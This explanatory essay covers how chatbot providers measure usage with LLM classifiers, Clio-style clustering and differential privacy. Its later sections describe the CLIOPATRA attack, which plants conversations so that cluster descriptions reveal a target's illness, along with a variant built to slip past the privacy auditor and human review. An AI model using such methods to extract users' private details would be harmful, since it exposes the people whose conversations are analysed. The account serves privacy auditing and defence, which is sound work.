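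Long conversations are hard to label when they change subject. If someone edits a contract for twenty minutes and then asks where to have dinner, OpenAI's model labels whichever message the researchers sampled. That label describes the conversation poorly, but over a large sample each topic still gets about its correct share of messages. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella assigned topics from the first five exchanges of each conversation, so they would miss the question about dinner. Their method saved money, but it probably undercounts topics that people tend to raise late in a conversation.

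Labelling single messages can introduce errors of its own. The blogger gave OpenAI's work prompt an invented conversation that was entirely about work but ended with a casual remark, and the classifier returned 0, meaning non-work. The study counted sampled messages, so only the remark itself would be mislabelled, and the blogger overstates the problem in concluding that a final "thanks" makes the whole thread count as non-work. Still, if such remarks are common in work conversations, the study understates work use somewhat.

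### Forced answers

A model will usually answer a question about a conversation even when the conversation gives no basis for an answer. Anthropic's August 2026 guidance for outside researchers illustrates this with a hypothetical facet about users' attitudes to running. The model might label someone who asked for book recommendations as disliking running, because reading is sedentary. In the published totals, that guess would look the same as a real complaint about running.

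Questions about problems are the most likely to mislead. Suppose the chatbot made a serious mistake in 30 of 1,000 conversations, and the researchers ask the model to describe what it did wrong in each. They will get 1,000 descriptions of mistakes, a few serious but most trivial, such as a correct answer that could have been more cautious. Grouping the descriptions then gives the trivial mistakes their own titles, which can make them sound worse than they were.

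Anthropic advises giving the model an explicit option to report no issue, such as "nothing notable" or "n/a". Alternatively, researchers can first use a separate classifier to find the conversations that have a problem, and ask the model to describe only those. Both methods should help a lot, but neither fully solves the problem. Anthropic says that Claude tends to name an issue when asked to characterise a conversation, even if the issue is minor, so it may choose the "nothing notable" option too rarely. Researchers can test for this by running the question on public conversations that people have already judged to be fine and counting how often the model still reports a problem.

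A badly worded question can make a whole set of results misleading. In Anthropic's pilot, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford used roughly 250,000 conversations to study how people feel while using Claude and how this relates to Claude's behaviour. Anthropic's staff read the description of every cluster before handing over the results. They removed one facet because they strongly suspected that a misphrased prompt had made its descriptions misleading, a problem that the trial run on WildChat hadn't prevented.

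This review caught an error that was visible in the descriptions. It would probably have missed a question that produced plausible but wrong descriptions. Such errors are especially likely to go unnoticed in facets about feelings, because Anthropic's published accuracy tests covered only conversation topics. The company tells researchers not to cite those tests in support of facets about emotions or the model's behaviour.

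Only some of OpenAI's prompts include an option for conversations that are unclear or fit no category. The topic classifier can return "other" or "unclear", and the work-activity classifier can return that none of the activities fits. The work classifier has to return 1 or 0, even for someone learning Python who might want a new job or a hobby. *When Less Is More* used a middle category for weakly work-related queries, and most of the disagreements were between neighbouring categories. With only two categories, each of those borderline queries would have been labelled as work or non-work, and a small change in the prompt could have switched the labels of many at once.

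### When the labelling changes

Providers replace their models every few months, and a newer model may label conversations differently even with the same prompt. If the provider switches labelling models partway through a series, the resulting change in the labels can look like a change in people's behaviour.

Two rates describe a classifier's errors on a yes-or-no question. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it labels as cases, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it labels as non-cases. Suppose that work actually makes up 30% of messages in both March and April. In March, the provider uses a model with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, which labels 0.85 × 30 + 0.05 × 70 = 29% of messages as work. In April, the provider switches to a model with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. The share labelled as work rises to 0.95 × 30 + 0.10 × 70 = 35.5%,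 although the true share is still 30%.

Rewording the prompt can have the same effect. OpenAI's first Signals release used the same prompts as the 2025 study, which removes one source of breaks between them. A provider can best avoid the others by relabelling old conversations with the new method, if it still has them. Otherwise, it can run both methods on the same month's conversations and publish both results to show how much the labels changed.

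The size of that jump depends on how common the category is, so subtracting the same amount from all later months isn't quite right. With the two models above, the jump is 6.5 points when work makes up 30% of messages and 8 points when it makes up 60%.

### Correcting for known errors

If researchers know a classifier's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true share from the observed one. Epidemiologists have long done this for imperfect medical tests, with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models. The observed share consists of true cases that the classifier caught and non-cases that it flagged by mistake:

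observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 labels 20% of conversations as legal work. The true share is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.85, or 17.6%. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, about 176 are legal work, and the classifier labels about 159 of those correctly. It also wrongly labels about 41 of the other 824 as legal work, which brings the total to 200.

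The correction can be large. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model flagged signs of mental ill health in 29.4% of 2,977 British police incident logs. Human reviewers found that it flagged too many, and a correction based on their review lowered the estimate to 22.9% (95% interval 19.4% to 26.7%).

The formula can also be applied to OpenAI's headline result, that the observed share of work messages fell from 47% to 27%. If the classifier had the error rates in the legal example throughout, the true share fell from about 49% to 26%, so constant errors would have made the change look smaller than it was. If the true share had instead stayed at 49%, the classifier's sensitivity would have had to drop from 90% to about 50% in a year, with specificity unchanged. Changes in people's habits may have affected the error rates a little, but hardly that much.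 The blogger's suggestion that classification bias might explain the trend is therefore unconvincing, although the exact percentages remain uncertain.

The error rates are also estimates. If the specificity of 0.95 came from a test on 100 non-cases, the real value could plausibly be between 0.89 and 0.98. The corrected share of legal work would then be between 11% and 20%, before allowing for uncertainty about the sensitivity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty by repeating the whole calculation 10,000 times with resampled data and error rates, and reporting the spread of the results.

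That study also has to assume that GPT-5.4, its labelling model, makes errors at the same rate in all 65,704 pairs of review comments as in the 164 used for testing. This assumption is the hardest to defend for chatbot logs. A provider might measure error rates on WildChat and use them to correct estimates for its own traffic, where the rates could be different. If the specificity is 0.95 on WildChat but 0.90 on the provider's conversations, which may contain more borderline cases, the true share of legal work is 12.5%, not the 17.6% the provider would calculate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) recommends drawing the test cases from the same sample as the data, but providers that don't let anyone read the conversations can't do that.

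The error rates must also refer to the same unit as the share, so error rates for single messages can't correct a share of conversations. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tested a model that checks customer-service-style agents for defects, could illustrate the correction only roughly, because it measured sensitivity per type of defect and the correction requires sensitivity per turn of conversation.

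A label with many categories needs more than two error rates, because each topic can be mistaken for each of the others. For OpenAI's 24 topics, there are 552 such rates, far too many to estimate from 149 examples. People barely agree on some labels, such as interaction quality, so there is no reliable set of correct answers from which to calculate sensitivity.

The formula breaks down when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the classifier is then no better than guessing and the formula divides by zero. It can also give a negative share for rare categories. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that this happens whenever the observed share is below the false-positive rate. If the classifier in the legal example had flagged 3% of conversations, the corrected share would be −2.4%.

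If something occurs in one conversation in a thousand, about half of a classifier's flags will be wrong even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, concludes that at these low rates a count corrected for labelling errors is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect. To show that a classifier's specificity is at least 99.9%, researchers would have to test it on about 3,000 non-cases and find no false positives.

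## Grouping conversations by topic

An open-ended question such as "what is the user's request?" produces almost as many different answers as there are conversations, so researchers have to group similar answers before counting them. Anthropic's Clio is the best-documented system for doing this. Tamkin and colleagues published most of its prompts and settings in 2024, and other researchers have since built their own versions from that description.

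### From a conversation to a category

In one of the paper's examples, a WildChat user typed "how can solve gpu consume when use trainer.train for finetuning llm". The user was fine-tuning a language model (training it further on new data), and the job was using too much of the graphics processor (GPU).

Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model, first reads the conversation and answers the question in at most two sentences of English. In this example, it wrote that the user wanted code or guidance on reducing GPU consumption when fine-tuning a large language model. The same request in perfect English would have produced a similar summary, which makes the two conversations easier to group.

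A second program turns the summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding or vector. The program learned from more than a billion pairs of texts to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The numbers work like map coordinates, but with 768 dimensions instead of two. The GPU summary should be close to one about the cost of training a model and far from one about baking a cake.

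An algorithm called k-means then divides the points into groups. The researchers choose the number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the points. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

total = Σⱼ Σ_{v in Cⱼ} ‖v − cⱼ‖²

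Here Cⱼ is one of the groups, cⱼ is its centre and v is a point in it. The total is the sum of the squared distances from each point to the centre of its group.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes a title and a short description for each group. It receives 50 random summaries from the group and the 50 summaries outside the group that are closest to its centre. Without the outside examples, dozens of neighbouring groups might get the same title, "Help with programming". The model titled the group containing the GPU question "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation".

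A large sample produces thousands of groups, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the groups' titles and descriptions and uses k-means again to divide them into neighbourhoods of about 40, which are small enough for Claude to read at once. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, removes duplicates, assigns each group to the best category and renames the categories to fit their contents. Clio repeats the process, shrinking the list by the same factor each time. With three levels, 1,000 groups would become 100 and then 10.

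The GPU question's group went into "Implement and explain machine learning algorithms and models", and then into the top-level category "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". A question about what is epistemologically but not metaphysically real ended up in the same top-level category. Estimating the amount of programming by adding up the top-level programming categories would therefore miss the GPU question. Rankings of these categories also depend on how broadly Claude defines them. "Web and mobile application development" came first on Claude.ai, with over 10% of conversations, but might not have if Claude had split web and mobile into separate categories.

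Summarising accounts for $45.00 of the estimated $48.81 cost for 100,000 conversations. Titles cost $3.75 and the hierarchy $0.06. The estimate assumes an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation. At 10,000 tokens and the same prices, the total would be about $274.

### Borders on a continuum

Tamkin and colleagues describe types of conversation as a continuum, with no clear gaps between them, but k-means still divides it into separate clusters. Suppose six conversations about programming lie at positions 1 to 6 on a line, from fixing a bug at one end to learning a concept at the other.

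| Number of groups | Division | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | {1, 2, 3} {4, 5, 6} | 4.0 |
| 3 | {1, 2} {3, 4} {5, 6} | 1.5 |
| 4 | {1, 2} {3, 4} {5} {6} | 1.0 |
| 4 | {1} {2, 3} {4, 5} {6} | 1.0 |

Conversations 3 and 4 are in different groups when k is 2 and in the same group when k is 3, although their positions haven't changed. When k is 4, two different divisions are equally good, and the one that k-means finds depends on where its centres start. The lowest possible total also falls as k rises, and reaches zero when every conversation has its own group. Researchers therefore can't use the formula to determine how many groups there really are.

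Even material that people have already sorted into subjects can fail to form clearly separate groups. *JE-IRT* (2025) applied k-means to embeddings of exam questions from 57 subjects, using between 37 and 87 groups. At every setting, the questions were not much closer to their own group than to the next nearest one.

### Choosing the number of groups and the question

Tamkin and colleagues adjust k to the size of the sample but don't publish the values. Someone running a network of fake accounts could use those values to work out how much traffic the network could send before its conversations formed their own group.

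Group sizes differ widely in other studies. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a simplified Clio at Google and aimed for about 150 conversations per group. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, received from Anthropic 185 groups of requests covering 249,834 Claude conversations, or about 1,350 per group. A topic that makes up one in a thousand conversations in that sample would have about 250, enough for its own group at *URANIA*'s target size but less than a fifth of Anthropic's average group. Privacy rules may explain part of the difference, because Anthropic merges or drops groups that are too small.

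The question researchers ask about each conversation affects the grouping as much as the number of groups does. If they ask about the user's style of prompting instead of the request, the GPU question might be grouped with a recipe request typed in the same hurried way. Shao and colleagues, who worked at Stanford as part of Anthropic's pilot, had the same conversations grouped by several questions. Besides the 185 groups of requests, they got 123 groups of things users were learning and 61 groups of high-stakes tasks.

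Grouping probably works better for topics than for feelings. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) used AI agents rather than k-means alone to group texts that people had already labelled. It measured how well the groups matched the labels using the adjusted Rand index, which is based on whether two groupings put the same pairs of texts together. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. It was 0.71 for banking questions but only 0.09 for emotions. Some of that gap may be due to the human labels, since people often disagree about emotions too.

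### What grouping finds and what it misses

In Anthropic's public summary of Clio, Tamkin and colleagues list smaller groups that few people would have put on a fixed list of topics, such as dream interpretation, crossword hints, disaster preparedness and counting the r's in "strawberry". Researchers can also compare the groups with other facets, such as language. Conversations about ageing populations and elder care were more common in Japanese and Chinese than in the sample as a whole.

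Grouping conversations by topic tends to hide rare cases. K-means assigns every conversation to a group, so a single unusual one joins the nearest group and gets a title that describes the other conversations there. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

New topics can also be hard to detect. Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALLIOPE* that an embedding program may handle a topic poorly if it emerged after the program's training. Clio's prompt also has the model leave out proper nouns, so a sudden interest in one new product could look like general interest in software. The model sometimes includes them anyway, as in a published WildChat summary that mentions Minecraft.

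Cohen and colleagues at Google also consider Clio's basic design convoluted and lossy. Clio produces a detailed summary, converts it into numbers (an embedding), and then has to reconstruct a description from the resulting groups. Their own system doesn't use embeddings. A language model extracts keywords from each text, proposes topics based on the most common keywords, and assigns each summary to a topic. This makes the reason for a grouping easier to follow, but processing over a million short requests costs about $175, compared with $40 for URANIA, which uses embeddings. Rare topics can still disappear because the model proposes topics from common keywords.

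### Comparing one run with another

Repeated runs on the same data can produce different groups, partly because k-means starts from different points and partly because the wording of the summaries varies. Anthropic warns that this variation can split one topic across several groups or combine several small topics into one group.

Suppose a May run puts 2% of conversations in a group called "Edit commercial contracts". In June, people ask for just as much help with contracts, but the June run splits those conversations between "Edit commercial contracts" (1.1%) and "Review leases and service agreements" (0.9%). A reader who tracks only the first title would conclude that contract work had fallen by almost half.

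How much the groups change between runs depends on the data. *TriTopic* (2026), which proposes a more stable method, found that repeated runs of standard methods often had an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72 with each other. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) got highly stable groups from its own method on most collections, including LMSYS chats, but not on insurance conversations or feedback on code. Code conversations can reasonably be grouped by type of question or by programming language, so there is no single best division. This matters particularly for Claude, because coding is its largest use.

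Researchers can make runs more comparable by keeping the old groups and assigning new conversations to them. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) does this for customer support, splitting and merging groups as topics change, and reports what percentage of groups survive from one period to the next. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of customer comments, found that a fixed set of categories made repeated answers more stable, but warns that rebuilding the set could bring the instability back. Keeping the old groups can also repeat the same errors every month.

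### The accuracy tests of 2024

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio by having people check the output of each step on real conversations and by running the whole system on synthetic conversations whose topics the researchers already knew.

| Test | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or concerning conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate summaries | 93% | 98% |
| Accurate group titles | 99% | 96% |
| Accurate titles for broader categories | 95% | 99% |
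| Synthetic conversations matched to the right topic | 94% | 84% |

The paper reports that 96% of 200 conversation summaries were accurate. Half of the conversations came from traffic that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, so the 93% accuracy on the other half is a better guide to ordinary use. With only 100 conversations in that half, the true rate could plausibly be between 86% and 97%. Most errors were in long conversations with several topics, where the summary left some out. The model tended to keep the more harmful requests, which could make harmful topics look slightly more common than they are.

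Reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups and found that about 3% of the conversations in a group didn't clearly belong there. This is a good result, but a group can pass this test and still be missing half of the conversations on its topic. Reviewers would notice a cake recipe in a group about contracts, but not a contract conversation that had been put in a group about small businesses.

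The synthetic test covers the whole process. The researchers wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude invent narrower topics within them and write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and grouped the conversations before seeing the categories, then assigned each group to one of the 20. It placed 94% of conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

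Clio received the 20 categories, so the 94% figure doesn't measure how well it discovers categories by itself. When Clio had to invent the categories, most were sensible, but it put many geopolitics questions in one called "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

The test was probably also easier than real traffic. Claude models both wrote and analysed the conversations, so the same associations shaped the writing and the analysis. If Claude writes too narrow a range of conversations about financial planning, for example, Clio will recognise them easily. Claude also wrote the Georgian conversations, and its Georgian may be tidier than what people type on their phones. Each test conversation began from a single topic, whereas some real ones cover several. The categories averaged almost a thousand conversations each, so the test provides little evidence of how well Clio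 handles rare topics.

Clio's lower score of 84% on 19,488 conversations across 18 concerning topics is harder to interpret. Some of the topics overlapped, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. Tamkin and colleagues also suspect that Claude's reluctance to write harmful material made the test conversations worse, in which case part of the drop came from the test rather than from Clio.

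### Newer tests

Anthropic's August 2026 guidance still cites the 3% error rate from 2024. Newer models probably write better summaries than Claude 3 Haiku did, but better summaries wouldn't necessarily improve the boundaries between k-means clusters.

Tests by other researchers have found lower accuracy, though on harder tasks. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to title 64 groups of texts based on examples inside and near each group, much as Clio does. A model then matched new texts to the right title 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% for chance. This model had to choose among 64 titles, several of which might fit, while Clio's reviewers only had to decide whether a conversation fitted its assigned group.

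Liu and colleagues ran their simplified Clio on public LMSYS chats and had a model rate how well each group's description summarised individual conversations. The average rating was below 1.4 out of 5. A description of 150 conversations can't include much about any one of them, so a low score was likely even if the groups were good. Still, the score suggests that readers shouldn't treat a group's description as an account of a typical conversation.

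Cohen and colleagues tested their own version of Clio, built with Google's models, on collections of human-written text instead of synthetic text, including banking questions labeled by people. When comparing systems, they added human judges and models from other companies, because a model might rate its own descriptions more highly. This design is fairer than the 2024 test. But many of the texts are single short requests, so the results don't measure how well Clio handles long conversations with several topics, where most of the errors in its summaries occurred.

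Researchers who use Clio for a new question still have to test how accurately it answers that question, and small tests can be misleading. Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations for each of their facets and found that the model's labels matched theirs 56% of the time. They reworded the prompts until agreement on those conversations reached 100%. The rewording probably helped, but they measured the final score on the same conversations they had used to improve the prompts. Even on ten new conversations, a perfect score would be compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 70%.

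## Protecting users' privacy in published results

An accurate description of a cluster can still give away something private. If the staff of a small company all ask a chatbot about the same unreleased product, a good title for their conversations might reveal it. Providers therefore try to remove identifying details before researchers or the public see any results. Anthropic mainly uses a series of imperfect filters. OpenAI also adds random noise to its published figures, which provides a mathematical guarantee of privacy but makes small numbers unreliable.

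### Clio's four layers

Tamkin and colleagues count as private anything that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. Clio first instructs the model that summarises each conversation to leave out contact details and all proper nouns, including names and places. After grouping the summaries, Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts, so one person with 500 similar conversations can't form a published cluster. It also instructs the model that writes the cluster descriptions to leave out private information. Finally, a model called the privacy auditor scores each description from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that are too specific.

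| Score | What the text could identify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person or very small group | A named man's argument with his girlfriend |
| 2 | A particular organisation or community | A jingle for a named start-up |
| 3 | A few thousand people | An invitation to visit family in Springfield, Ohio |
| 4 | Someone, but only with a lot of context | Recipes for the regulars at a beachside coffee shop |
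| 5 | Nobody | The difference between lists and sets in Python |

Tamkin and colleagues consider a score of 3 or more acceptable. The score depends on whether a text could identify someone, not on how sensitive it is. In the auditor's instructions, a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts is an example of a 5 because it could apply to a great many people.

The researchers ran the auditor at three stages on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, as did about 1.5% of the summaries. Almost all of the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

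However, the sample probably produced few clusters. It would have produced about 50 if each held 100 conversations, the size that Tamkin and colleagues assume in their cost estimate. With no problems found in 50 clusters, the true rate could still be as high as 6%.

The auditor is also one of the layers it was used to measure, so a kind of leak that it can't detect would get through without showing up in the results. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 1,237 cluster descriptions, about half of which they had edited to include fictional private details, and it classified 98% correctly. Errors at that rate could alone produce a figure of 1.5%, so the result for summaries is only rough. The test is good evidence that the auditor catches explicit details such as names and addresses, but weaker evidence that it catches details that identify someone only in combination.

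*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether cluster descriptions leak private information when they quote users. Mehta generated 3,000 synthetic conversations and planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in about 60% of them. When the descriptions quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters with planted strings leaked at least one. The leaks stopped after Mehta dropped clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and ran a program that deletes anything resembling an email address, a phone number or a planted string. The program had been given patterns that matched the planted strings, so the test was easier than removing private information from real text. The program would also miss a phrase such as "the developer from Palo Alto who posted about their startup".

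These protections apply when Anthropic uses Clio for research. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the company's safety staff use a different version that lets them link results to individual accounts.

### OpenAI's design

To prepare its usage data, OpenAI first uses an internal language-model tool to delete personal details from each message. It then separates the message from the user's account, and classifiers assign the message labels from fixed lists, such as "cooking and recipes". Researchers see only these labels, which can't carry over a user's own words, so this design avoids the leaks that Mehta measured.

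*How People Use ChatGPT* also compared usage across occupations, which meant linking accounts to employment records. The HBS AI Institute explains that an outside company held this data in a data clean room, where the researchers could run only pre-approved queries that returned totals. According to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, each total had to cover at least 100 users.

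Combining several fixed labels can still single someone out. A table of 332 work activities in 50 states for five age groups would have 83,000 cells, so 100,000 messages would average about one per cell. Anyone who knew a user's state and age could then look up what that person had probably asked about. OpenAI doesn't publish a table like that, but smaller tables can cause the same problem for unusual users. OpenAI therefore adds enough random noise in Signals to provide what it calls a "mathematical guarantee of message-level privacy".

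### Differential privacy

Suppose 40 people in a town have asked a chatbot about bankruptcy. A neighbour knows about 39 of them and suspects one more person. An exact count would confirm the suspicion. If the provider adds a small random number to the count before publishing it, a published 41 could be 40 plus 1 or 39 plus 2, and the neighbour can't be sure which.

Differential privacy limits how much the neighbour can learn. Liu and colleagues use the standard definition. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and for any set E of possible results:

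Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

In the example, x includes the suspected person's conversation and x′ doesn't. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. The number δ (delta), often 1 in 100,000, is a small allowance for results that break the limit.

If ε is 1 and δ is 0, including the record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e, or about 2.72. A neighbour who starts with even odds that the person asked about bankruptcy can reach odds of at most 2.72 to 1, or a probability of 73%. A neighbour who starts at 1% can reach at most 2.7%. These limits hold whatever else the neighbour knows. They weaken quickly as ε grows, and at an ε of 5, even odds can become 148 to 1.

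With the usual method and an ε of 1, a single published count is within three of the true count about 97% of the time. Noise this small makes no practical difference to a count of 40,000, but it can make a count of 4 useless.

The guarantee covers one record at a time, and in Signals a record is one message. If someone had five messages about bankruptcy in the data, the limit at an ε of 1 would be 148 instead of 2.72. This probably matters little for Signals, because the sample is small. ChatGPT handles roughly 75 billion messages a month, and the first release sampled 100,000. Someone who sends 1,000 messages a month would have about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a month's sample.

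### Urania

Tamkin and colleagues say Clio has no formal privacy guarantee because noise is easy to add to a count but not to a sentence. Liu and colleagues at Google designed *Urania* to avoid this problem. It embeds conversation summaries much as Clio does, but its later steps differ.

Urania first finds cluster centres with a version of k-means that adds noise, so that no single conversation can noticeably move a centre. It then assigns each conversation to its nearest centre, adds noise to the cluster sizes and skips clusters that seem too small. A language model takes a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts how often each keyword was picked, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common keywords. Another model writes the cluster's description from these keywords alone.

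The last model never sees a conversation or a summary, so it can't leak one, whatever instructions it ignores. Anything computed only from differentially private results is also differentially private, which means that writing the description adds nothing to ε. The other steps all use the conversations, and their ε values add up:

total ε = ε for clustering + ε for keyword counts + ε for cluster sizes

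In the experiments, Liu and colleagues used an additional ε of 1 to choose the keyword list from the data. They ran Urania on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and measured the share of topics found by their simplified, non-private version of Clio that also appeared in Urania's results.

| Setting | Clustering | Keyword counts | Cluster sizes | Keyword list | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
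| No privacy | – | – | – | – | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

Even the strongest setting, "high privacy", has a total ε of 5, so an observer's odds could rise by a factor of 148. That setting leaves only 300 topic clusters, compared with about 3,700 at the weakest. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the noisy clustering, which puts many centres where there are no conversations nearby. They couldn't tell which topics were lost, but rare ones seem the most likely.

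A language model asked which of two descriptions better summarised a conversation chose Urania's surviving description over the non-private one 62–70% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that the keywords make the descriptions more focused. Urania might therefore be good enough for listing the most common uses, but it would be a poor way to look for unexpected ones.

### An attack on a copy of Clio

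Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on ordinary conversations from people who weren't trying to defeat it. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an attacker could make a system like Clio reveal what a particular person had discussed. The attacker plants conversations in the data, hoping that Clio will cluster them with the target's and that the cluster's description will name the target's illness. Kairouz, who works at Google, is also a co-author of *Urania*.

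The attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and has a list of 47 possible illnesses that includes the right one. The attacker also knows which models the system uses and the minimum cluster size, can open accounts and send conversations, and can read the published descriptions. The experiment always included the target's conversation in the data, whereas a real study that sampled 1% of conversations would miss it 99% of the time.

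The researchers built a local copy of Clio rather than attacking Anthropic's live system. They ran it on 1,000 WildChat conversations plus synthetic medical chats from 100 invented targets, one target at a time. They tried four families of models and left out the auditor so that they could test it separately. A language model given only the age, gender and symptom guessed the illness correctly for 22% of targets.

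| Models in the copy | Correct when the attacker always guesses | Targets for whom a cautious attacker guesses | Correct among those guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The study's headline figure is that the attack works in up to 65% of cases. This comes from the copy of Clio that used Qwen models, with an attacker who guesses only when a description names an illness. The figure is 17% with Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts.

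The attack also became much less effective in larger samples. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it exposed 26 of the 100 targets among 1,000 conversations, 8 among 10,000 and 2 among 100,000. Anthropic's published studies have used about 250,000 conversations or more. In the study that Stanford researchers designed, clusters of requests averaged about 1,350 conversations, compared with 50 in the attack experiment. The attack would probably succeed less often with samples and clusters that large. Annamalai and colleagues reply that privacy has to hold for every user, including the unusual ones, and by that standard exposing two of the 100 targets is a failure.

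Their most damaging result for Clio is that its auditor flagged none of the 163 cluster descriptions they gave it from which the attacker had confidently recovered an illness. It scored more than half of them 5, often on the grounds that age, gender and a common medical condition don't identify anyone by themselves. The auditor was arguably right under its instructions, because the descriptions identified the target only to someone who already knew something about them, and the auditor has no access to what a reader already knows.

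A minimum cluster size of 50 conversations likewise protects a user only if the other 49 come from unrelated people. Differential privacy doesn't depend on who wrote the other conversations, so Annamalai and colleagues also tried the attack on a version of Urania. With Claude models and an ε of 25, the attacker's confident guesses were right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio. At an ε of 50, they were right 65% of the time with Claude models and 100% with Qwen models. Both ε values are far too high for the formal guarantee to be meaningful, so any protection came from the noise happening to disrupt this particular attack.

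### Anthropic's threat model and the Imperial audit

In August 2026, Anthropic published a threat model (a statement of which attacks a system should withstand) for the data it shares with outside researchers. It lists four harms: linking a person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about a person, learning one about a small recognisable group, and exposing an organisation's private plans. The imagined attacker is a competent outsider who knows how the system works, has all the published data and the best AI models, and can search anything public.

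An attack can succeed under this definition without identifying any one individual. Anthropic gives the example of narrowing a cluster down to twenty real people, which matters far more if the cluster is about ending a relationship than about swimming.

Before publication, Anthropic gave the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London an earlier version of the threat model and the clusters from its first three outside studies. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with an offer of more. It reidentified no users and found no violation of the threat model, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't count this as a violation, since it didn't expose any person or organisation, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and change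 how it generates descriptions.

Anthropic's threat model includes attackers who plant conversations. Anthropic considers this attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It announces the sampling period only after a study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant the conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The conversations would also have to be randomly sampled from a very large amount of traffic, land in the right cluster and get past both automated and human review.

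Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit doesn't rule out their attack. The Imperial team looked for leaks in clusters that Anthropic had already produced, while their attacker adds conversations before the clusters are made. They also point out that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Anthropic's point that an attacker wouldn't know the question doesn't apply to the people who wrote it. The main remaining obstacle is the number of conversations an attacker would need, potentially millions. Annamalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's own September 2026 report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors already operate on that scale.

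Human review may be a weaker obstacle than Anthropic suggests. Annamalai and colleagues tried a version of the attack designed to produce harmless-looking descriptions. With Claude models, only about 15% of the descriptions mentioned the target's age, gender or symptoms, and the attack worked about as often as the earlier version.

The audit is good evidence that people who only read the published clusters are unlikely to identify anyone. No published test shows whether planted conversations would work against Anthropic's live system. Anthropic could settle much of this by letting auditors plant conversations during a real study and try to recover details about people who had agreed to be targets.

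Annamalai and colleagues argue that OpenAI's and Google's systems could also be vulnerable, because neither company mentions planted conversations in its privacy analysis, but they didn't test either system. OpenAI's fixed labels would make it hard to extract a detail such as the name of an illness, but an attacker could still use planted accounts to push a small group over the 100-user minimum.

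### How suppression changes the totals

Raising the minimum cluster size protects users better, but it also removes more conversations from the published results. Some subjects lose more than others because they split into many small topics. Suppose a study of 10,000 conversations suppresses every cluster with fewer than 100 conversations. If programming questions form a few large clusters, while many legal questions fall into small ones about tenancies, visas or divorce, the published results would underrepresent legal questions.

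| Subject | True number | Suppressed | Published | True share | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 40% | 42.6% |
| Legal questions | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 10% | 6.4% |
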